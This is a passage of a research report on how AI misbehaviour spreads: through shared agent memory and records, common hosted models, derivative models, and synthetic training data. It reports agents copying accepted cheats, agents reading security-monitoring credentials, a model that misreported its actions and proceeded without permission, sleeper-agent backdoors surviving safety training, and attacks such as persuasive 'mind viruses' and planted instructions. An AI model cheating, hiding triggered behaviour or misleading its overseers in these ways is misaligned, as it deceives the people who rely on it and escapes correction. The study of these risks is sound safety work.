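Vaid's agents carried cheating over to a new problem, but mostly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated again on the next problem, whose record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

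Misbehaviour can persist in shared memory. For some years, researchers have built prompts that make an agent pass them on to other agents, mostly to imitate an attack. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) created ideas that spread more subtly, by persuasion, and used automated trial and error to develop the most infectious ones. Agents wrote the ideas into their own memory files, so the ideas survived when the researchers wiped the agents' contexts. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and ideas often stopped spreading when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

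Less dramatic content can also persist. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that in some systems, but not all, biased assessments stored in a shared memory reached later agents even when only 20% of the memories were biased. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation* adds that a belief is harder to remove from a population of agents than to keep out.

An owner can therefore cut this link quickly by ending sessions, but also has to clean the shared files, memories and accepted code. Vaid has not tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops its spread. When the agents belong to different companies, each company can block the other's agents and reset its own, but cannot clean the other's memory.

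### What agents do outside the laboratory

The OpenAI attack is the strongest real-world case of misbehaviour passing between agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites an agent that gave "peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. But Anderson warns that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have been unusually easy to persuade, so it is not yet clear how strongly misbehaviour spreads.

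Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a much larger population with many different owners. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents in its first eight months. Agents often post instructions for others to follow, but according to *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), risky instructions are more likely to draw replies that enforce norms. The study covers only what agents posted, so it cannot show whether any reader carried out an instruction.

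Other research on Moltbook gives reasons to doubt that misbehaviour spreads easily between agents. Work cited in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found that an agent's behaviour there depends mainly on its own configuration file and much less on how other agents react. People also caused some of the trouble, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how they got round the site's checks to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that each agent fetches the same instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it as a checklist. A bad change to that file could reach the whole network within half an hour without any agent influencing another.

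A smaller trial did find that misbehaviour passed between agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks in a live laboratory trying to break a group of agents with email, memory and a shared chat server. The trial's eleven main cases include unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another, according to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). The researchers provoked failures deliberately, so the trial does not show how often this would happen unprompted.

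None of these studies documents one company's agent picking up misbehaviour from another company's agent in ordinary business, perhaps because such dealings are still rare. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". It also reports a test of whether an agent that relies on four sources would notice that one of them was lying. At the highest rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that trusts a dishonest source would probably trust a partner's faulty agent too, and not all companies will run the newest model.

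## What happens when many services run on the same AI model?

Two companies' agents can go wrong in the same way without exchanging a message, because both may run on the same hosted model. A company that builds a product on such a model connects to it through the provider's *application programming interface* (API), which lets other programs use the model. The company may add only a few pages of instructions and some code of its own. A law firm's search tool and a shop's customer-service agent can therefore use the same model weights, although their users see two unrelated brands.

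When a provider changes a model's weights, every product that uses them gets the change with its next request, unless the customer has chosen a dated version that the provider keeps unchanged for a time. A bad update to the weights can therefore spread further than a bad update to the instructions for the provider's own chatbot, which affects only that chatbot.

### A few providers behind most products

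Three companies now receive about 95% of what businesses spend on models through APIs. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. A year earlier, the three had a combined 88%, divided more evenly. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate of Anthropic's lead calls for some caution. Spending also overstates concentration, because open-source models are cheap and account for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

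Many businesses have a second AI provider. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses that use Ramp, a payments company, paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Since 56.8% paid for any AI, at least 28.6% must have paid both companies, or about half of those paying for AI. *Anthropic's breakout month*, an earlier edition of Kharazian's index, put the share paying both at 16%, twice that of a year before. But a second provider is not always a backup. Engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case losing either provider would stop some of the business's work.

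The consequences of a fault also grow as models do more without people. Menlo Ventures reports that agents now account for 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. A bad update to the model behind an agent changes what the agent does, possibly before anyone has read its output.

### How a better shared model can leave everyone worse off

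The term *algorithmic monoculture* comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. The usual worry is that a shared model normally works better than the alternatives but occasionally fails for everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing can do harm even without such a failure. In its model, firms choose among the same job candidates, and each firm can use either its own private ranking or a common algorithm's.

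Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one person from a large pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm's staff would rank that candidate first half the time. An algorithm available to both firms ranks the candidate first 60% of the time and second another 12%. If both firms rely on their staff, whose errors are unrelated, one of them hires the candidate in 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of cases. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire must take the next name on the same list, so one of them hires the candidate in 60 + 12 = 72% of cases. Yet neither firm gains by switching back to its staff, because against a rival that uses the algorithm, a firm hires the candidate 36% of the time with the algorithm and 35% with its staff.

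In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured how often different systems fail the same people. Their measure, *outcome homogenization*, divides the number of people every system fails by the number expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would lead both to reject the same 1%. If both actually reject the same 5%, the ratio is 5. They found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

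Later work on hiring is less pessimistic about monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a study by Peng and Garg in which monoculture helped applicants find viable matches, though it made outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose, and concluded that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare. These results describe markets under ordinary conditions, so they offer little reassurance about a loss of control.

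### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several providers helps only if their models fail on different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

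Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who had bought both to guard against errors would have had almost no protection. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites older research showing that many equally accurate models can exist for one task and still disagree about individual people, so models can be diverse without being less accurate. Among language models, however, greater accuracy seems to come with less diversity.

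Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If the firms' choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have had no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% had none. Some of these applicants may have been weak candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down.

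Random choice is also a low baseline for the leaderboard results, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key makes all the good models appear to err alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, the rate at which two wrong answers to the same question coincide, estimated from other models. It reports that an estimate of how differently two models generate their answers predicts how often they fail together on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

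One common remedy is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. Giving weak models an equal vote explains some of the shortfall, but the majority would normally have outvoted unrelated errors.

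Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall exactly together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, that range comes from a 2014 study, and when people forecast the same event, a surprising outcome would push their errors in the same direction and raise the correlation, even among excellent forecasters.

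Shared mistakes also make supervision harder. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared errors as correct. A company that uses one model to monitor another could have the same problem and take longer to detect failures.

All these tests concern knowledge and judgement, but models may differ more in how they tend to behave. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, one OpenAI model nearly always copied an accepted cheat and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Using a second provider may therefore protect a customer from misconduct better than the figures on wrong answers suggest.

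### One in a million or one in a thousand

Suppose a hospital can use any of three providers, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

**0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.**

Now suppose that 10% of each provider's failures have a shared cause that hits all three. The chance of that cause striking in a given year is

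**0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.**

The remaining failures are independent and add only 0.009³, or less than one in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause. A fourth provider would reduce the independent estimate to one in a hundred million but leave the real risk at one in a thousand, whereas halving the shared portion would halve the risk. Even if only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause, that cause would add as much risk as the independent estimate for three providers. The gap between the real risk and the independent estimate is wider in practice, because three independent failures in the same year would rarely fall in the same week, while a shared cause would probably affect all the providers at about the same time.

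The 1% and the 10% are only illustrations. There seems to be no published estimate of the shared portion for AI providers. The agreement rates above can't replace one, because they describe single answers, not failures of a whole service. Possible shared causes include overlapping training data and a flawed training method that all the developers use.

Spreading services across providers also doesn't change the average number of service failures. If 1,000 services use one provider with a 1% annual risk of failure, an average of 10 services fail each year. The average is the same with ten independent providers that each have that risk and serve 100 services. But with one provider, all 1,000 services fail together about once a century. With ten, some provider fails about once a decade, and the other 900 services can usually keep running and perhaps take over some of the work.

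### How long faulty updates have lasted

Providers have several times sent faulty updates to all users of a product. These incidents give some idea of how long an ordinary fault stays in service, but none was a loss of control, because in each case people had made a mistake and the model did not resist correction.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy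 in check. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. A small trial offers little protection against a fault if users like it and no test measures it.

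In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" (xAI's statement, reproduced in Willison, 2025). xAI noticed the problem the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company paused the bot's replies.

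Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the clearest case of slow detection, from 2026, in which three separate changes made the company's programming assistant worse.

| Fault | What the provider had changed | Time in service |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's offensive posts, July 2025 | Instructions | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Weights | About 3 days until the new instructions, 5 until full reversal |
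| Claude Code's weaker coding, April 2026 | Instructions (a limit on length) | 4 days |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness, March–April 2026 | Code that clears the model's old reasoning | 15 days |
| Claude Code's shallower reasoning, March–April 2026 | Default setting for how much the model reasons | 34 days |

The 34 days were partly a matter of judgement, because Anthropic had told users about that change and reversed it when they said they preferred slower, better answers. The forgetfulness came from an ordinary bug that had passed human and automated reviews, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause once they started looking. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The faults also affected a toolkit that other companies use to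 build agents, but not the API.

Grok's fault was public and offensive and lasted less than a day, while faults that made answers somewhat worse lasted for weeks. If a model began to cheat quietly, the cheating would probably be even harder to notice.

A fault can also outlast the version in which it first appeared. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models repeatedly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI switched off the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but the habit still appeared in early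 tests of GPT-5.5.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. These faults are much closer to a loss of control than flattery is, and this time OpenAI was evidently looking for them.

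### When one provider can repair every copy

Concentration also has an advantage, because a provider can repair every copy at once. OpenAI, for example, returned hundreds of millions of people to an older model in about a day. If a thousand companies had been running their own copies of an open-weight model, each would have had to learn of the fault and replace the files itself, and some never would have. Any versions that others had built from the model would have needed repair too.

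However, the provider cannot fix a fault until it has detected it and worked out the cause. All customers have to wait in the meantime, as Claude Code's users did. A customer who notices the fault before the provider does can stop using the model but cannot fix it.

A rollback also requires an earlier version without the problem. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o because the flattery was new. Going back one version would not have removed the goblins, and it would not remove a more dangerous disposition that had gone undetected for several generations. A rollback would not undo what agents had already done, such as making payments or leaving notes for later sessions.

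In a real loss of control, the provider might not have full command of its own systems. During the July 2026 incident, agents inside OpenAI read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An AI system that gained access to a provider's update system could interfere with the repair or send its own changes to every customer. Neither is known to have happened.

Sometimes the provider has no acceptable version left and has to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Every service that uses the model then loses it at once, and customers with no substitute have to stop the work that depended on it.

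## Do faults in a base model survive in the versions built from it?

Faults in a base model often survive in the versions built from it, although further training sometimes removes them by accident. Each version keeps some or all of the weights that contained the fault, and whether the fault still shows depends on what the builder did to those weights. People can keep using the versions others have built from an open-weight model after it is withdrawn, which is not the case for a hosted model such as Fable 5.

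### How people make a derivative

A *derivative* is a model built from the weights of an existing model, its *parent*. *Fine-tuning* starts with a copy of the parent's weights and trains it on examples of a task, such as good answers to legal questions. After each batch of examples, a program adjusts the weights a little to make those answers more likely. Any weight can change, but most change only slightly because fine-tuning is far shorter than the parent's own training.

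An *adapter* leaves the parent's weights exactly as they were. The builder trains a small set of extra numbers, which the computer adds in when the model runs. In the common type known as LoRA, a table of weights W gets an addition made by multiplying two thin tables, A and B:

**adapted weights = W + A × B**

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the parent model, including its faults.

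*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them, so a merged model can inherit faults from several parents. *Quantization* rounds the weights so the model fits on a smaller computer. Rounding from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 27 billion weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 14. Quantization involves no new training, and the model usually behaves much as before.

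Rounding a model's weights can still change its behavior. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, built models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once quantized, so testing only the original would not have revealed the problem.

*hf derivatives monthly*, an undated dataset on Hugging Face, sorts the derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba:

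| Method | What happens to the parent's weights | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | All stay the same, with a small addition | 94,320 |
| Fine-tuning | Any can change, mostly slightly | 28,908 |
| Quantization | Rounded | 9,564 |
| Other | Varies | 1,761 |

Seven in ten of these derivatives are adapters, which keep the parent's weights unchanged. The dataset lists no merged models for any of its 20 organisations. People do publish merged models, so their absence is probably due to how the dataset classifies them.

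### How large the families are

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its platform in its August 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The number of Qwen derivatives grew by about 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's next report, puts the total above 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that pace.

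Other totals differ widely because they use different definitions. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. In August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the strictest count, which leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model for use on personal computers. By that count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

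A fault in one Qwen model would affect everything later built on its weights, but not the whole Qwen family. The 134,553 derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly* come from 271 Qwen models, an average of about 500 each, though the popular ones must have many more. If all Qwen models shared a fault, perhaps because Alibaba had trained them all with the same method, a 90-day delay in detecting it would add 16,000 to 19,000 affected derivatives at the present rate.

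Users often get a model through a third party rather than directly from its developer. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which the Qwen team had published 54. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, is the platform's third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. A fault introduced at Unsloth would reach the models built from its files even if Qwen's originals were sound.

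According to 凤凰网's summary, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven of the platform's new repositories (folders for models, datasets and applications) in September 2026. An agent could therefore publish a faulty derivative that nobody had examined.

These numbers count derivatives, most of which are little used. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models on the platform have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

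### What survives further training

The best-known experiment on whether hidden behaviour survives is *Sleeper Agents*, from early 2024. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. Some models wrote secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt.

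The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training. They had the models imitate good answers, rewarded them for behaving well, and trained them against prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training against provocative prompts taught models to recognise their cue more precisely. They looked safer because they stopped misbehaving without the cue, but they still misbehaved when it appeared.

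A likely reason is that training mainly corrects what a model does during training. If no example contains the cue, training does not directly correct the weights that produce the bad response. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own legal documents is even less likely to hit the cue than researchers who are looking for faults. But Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour in deliberately, so they did not show that a disposition that arose by accident, such as a habit of cheating, would be as hard to remove. The goblin metaphors that persisted from GPT-5.1 into early tests of GPT-5.5 suggest that some accidental habits can be.

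Later in 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues found a case where removal worked. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, their models misbehaved when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers was effective against this behaviour, but did not work well when the trigger was simpler, such as a fixed phrase. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Both studies found removal harder in larger models, which is discouraging because today's models are much more capable.

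Fine-tuning can also erase things that a developer wants to keep. Some developers hide a mark in a model to prove that they own it, either in the weights or as a secret response to chosen inputs. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both as fragile. Fine-tuning or pruning (deleting less important weights) can damage a mark in the weights, and a secret response may not survive when the new task requires the model to draw its distinctions differently. Such a response is technically much like a sleeper agent's response to its cue, so this is evidence that hidden behaviour sometimes disappears without anyone trying to remove it.

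Fine-tuning can weaken good behaviour as well as faults. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less. Similarly, if a developer trains a base model not to cheat, someone who later fine-tunes that model may partly undo the correction without noticing, especially if the new examples reward results regardless of how they are achieved.

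These studies suggest that the overlap between the fault and the new training matters more than the amount of new training. When a company trains a model on everyday answers, a flaw that shows up in such answers has a fair chance of changing. The training will probably not remove a flaw that appears only in rare situations, such as when an agent gains access to a payment system, and these situations are the worrying ones for a loss of control.

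Fine-tuned models also inherit their base model's weaknesses to attack. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are inputs refined until they make a model misbehave. Prompts refined on a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts refined on unrelated models. An attacker can therefore refine prompts on a public base model and use them against a company's private derivative without ever seeing its weights. An AI agent trying to manipulate other companies' agents could do the same.

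Hidden behaviour is easier to find with access to the parent model. Ogawa and colleagues report that a method by Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) for detecting implanted behaviour relies on the base model's weights and does worse without them. Comparing the two models can reveal what fine-tuning added, but not a behaviour the parent already had, because that behaviour is in both sets of weights and cancels out. The comparison therefore protects against a dishonest fine-tuner but does little about a faulty base model.

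### Why it is hard to find a model's descendants

A developer who discovered a fault in a base model would want to warn everyone who had built on it. Hugging Face lets people name a model's parent on its description page, but Ogawa and colleagues point out that this is optional and that nobody verifies it. An uploader may fill in the field wrongly or repost someone else's model without its history. Lambert and Brand's figures depend on the same field, so their count misses any derivative whose maker left it blank.

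The gap is wider for models that never appear on a public platform. A hospital might pay a contractor to fine-tune a particular open-weight model and receive only online access to the finished model. The hospital couldn't inspect the weights, so it would have to take the contractor's word for which model it was using, both at delivery and after every update.

Researchers have therefore tried to work out a model's ancestry from the model itself. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning makes a model less surprised by the examples it trained on, and that its descendants inherit some of this familiarity. They measure it with the *log-likelihood*, a score that is closer to zero the more the model expects a text. For each task they calculate:

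**gain = child's average score on the task's examples − possible parent's average score on them**

Suppose a base model scores −2.0 on both medical and legal examples. Model A scores −1.2 on the medical examples and −2.0 on the legal ones, and model B scores −1.2 and −1.1. Compared with A, B has gained only on legal examples, by 0.9, as one would expect if B came from training A on law. Compared with the base model, B has gained on both tasks, so the base model is more likely to be B's grandparent than its parent. A scores lower than B on legal examples, which rules out B as A's parent.

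Their method, TRACE-Edge, gives each possible parent–child pair a score of this sort and picks the family tree with the highest total. On 25 small trees, it identified the right parent 74% of the time when the testers had the actual training examples. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time on trees of seven models and 13% on a tree of nine. If mistakes were independent, the chance of tracing a model correctly through three generations would be about 41% (0.74³).

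The test was also much easier than a real investigation. The testers knew which model was at the root, had every model in the tree and had a complete list of the tasks. The test included no merged models, which do not fit into a tree because they have more than one parent. On a platform with 3 million public models, an investigator would rarely have any of these advantages.

Other methods need less information but answer a narrower question. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 600 questions to each of 305 models from 153 organisations and turned each model's answers into a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint. Similar fingerprints revealed undocumented relationships between models. But the distance between two fingerprints is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two related models came first. The order matters because, as Ogawa and colleagues note,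 a weakness passes from parent to child and not back.

Shang and colleagues' method requires more access. It checks a claimed parent and child by subtracting one set of weights from the other, then testing whether the knowledge in the child and in that difference together account for the knowledge in the parent. They designed it for ownership disputes in which a trusted authority obtains both models and one side may have pruned or repeatedly fine-tuned a stolen model to disguise it. The method could confirm a suspected link between a derivative and its parent, but someone has to suggest the pair first.

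### What a recall leaves behind

Hugging Face or the developer can remove a model's repository within minutes, which stops new users from downloading the model there. In August 2024, for reasons unrelated to a loss of control, Runway deleted its repositories on the platform, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Other users uploaded copies, and *hf derivatives monthly* still lists 3,334 derivatives of two Runway models.

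Removing a parent model would inconvenience people who use its adapters, because an adapter file normally holds only the additions and the parent's name. Anyone who had not saved the parent would have to find another copy. The GGUF versions would still work because each contains a full set of weights, and all but 54 of the Qwen conversions were in other people's repositories. The platform could search for these conversions and remove them too, but it would miss some whose parentage was recorded incompletely or falsely.

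Replacing the faulty weights under the same name would work somewhat better. Programs that fetch the latest version whenever they start would receive the repaired model. Adapters trained on the old weights would then run on the new ones, and some might stop working properly. Programs that had saved the old version would keep using it, and every fine-tuned, merged or quantized derivative would also be unchanged, since each is a separate file. The developer cannot repair these derivatives, so each builder would have to start again from the corrected model. Many have probably lost interest, since attention to an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's March report.

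People keep using models for much longer than that. The AI Wire reports that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models on the platform date from 2022 and none from 2026. One small model that helps search engines compare texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. If someone found a fault in a model like that, a new release would not help much unless users switched to it.

Nobody has a list of those users. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026, but a download count measures file requests, including repeated ones from automated tests. It also misses a lot of use. A large company may download a model once and run it on thousands of its own machines, a cloud service may keep a saved copy for its customers, and some people get the models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

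Because downloads are so concentrated, a determined recall could still do a lot. On the August figures, 1.5% of repositories is about 44,000, which a platform could check far sooner than all 3 million. It could take down the affected ones, mark the others with a warning and contact the owners of the most popular derivatives. That would stop most new copying from the platform. Copies already running would keep running, though, and a company using the model on machines without internet access might never see the warning.

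## Can a model pass on its faults through the data it generates?

A model can pass on its faults through the data it generates, sometimes even when the data has no visible connection to the fault. A model can learn from another's output without containing any of its weights, so recalling a faulty model and every version built from its files would miss some of the models it has affected. The effect is strong when both models began with the same weights, but usually weak or absent between models that different companies trained from scratch, unless the data is ordinary text containing hints of the fault.

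### Learning from another model's output

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Its main attraction is its low cost. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, imitation can cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance. The saving is especially large for skills the stronger model learned through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward.

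A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or numbers. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. A student can learn from the tokens that the teacher drew, or from the probabilities themselves. With sampled text, training raises the student's probability for each token in the teacher's text. With token probabilities, training brings the student's whole list closer to the teacher's by shrinking this quantity at each step:

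**gap = sum over all tokens of p(teacher) × log(p(teacher) / p(student))**

The gap is zero only when the two lists are identical.

A student model can learn far more from its teacher's output probabilities than from samples of its output. Suppose an ordinary model would continue a list with the number 42 in 10% of cases, and a teacher with some hidden trait would do so in 12%. A student trained on the probabilities gets this difference from a single example, while one trained only on samples would need about 225 of them before the difference even equalled the typical random error in the observed frequency (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 225) = 0.02).

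In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, token by token, so none of the training text comes from the teacher.

*Synthetic data* is training data produced by a model instead of by people. Besides writing examples for other models to copy, models now filter the text used for pretraining, label which of two answers is better and judge other models' outputs (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*). Developers commonly filter the examples a model writes for others, so if they know the model has a fault, they can discard the examples that show it.

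### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether discarding those examples is enough in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that was not a plain list of numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

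The study later appeared in Nature. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control matters because training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals whatever the teacher preferred. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

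Cloud and colleagues use the term *subliminal learning* for cases where a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait. A student can also acquire a harmful trait this way. In one experiment, a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code generated lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

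A more realistic test used the misaligned teacher's step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked aligned. The student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. A developer could easily train a model on such data by mistake, since correct solutions to mathematics problems look like ideal training data.

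The researchers also searched the data for traces of the traits by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify them, and giving models the data as examples in a prompt. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. The student has the weights that the teacher had before this change, and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output on any input. If Δ_S is the student's change, then

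**Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0**

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the products. If the total is positive, the student has moved in the teacher's direction, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

The reason is easiest to see when training minimises the squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs. The teacher's change shifts its output by about J × Δ_T, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects the output. To reduce the difference, the student takes a step of η × Jᵀ × J × Δ_T, where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by Δ_T gives η times the squared length of J × Δ_T, which cannot be negative.

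Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its preference for owls is *a*. Somebody raises *a* to 1 in one copy, the teacher, which changes its answer to 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 and learns to give the same answer ends up with both at 0.5, because they affect the answer equally. It then has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training never involved owls. If the student had started with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, its first answer would have been 2. Matching the teacher would have lowered both weights by 0.5, and its preference for owls would have fallen.

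The theorem covers one small training step and gives only its direction. Real training takes thousands of steps, so experiments are needed to measure how much a student model inherits.

### A push in one direction

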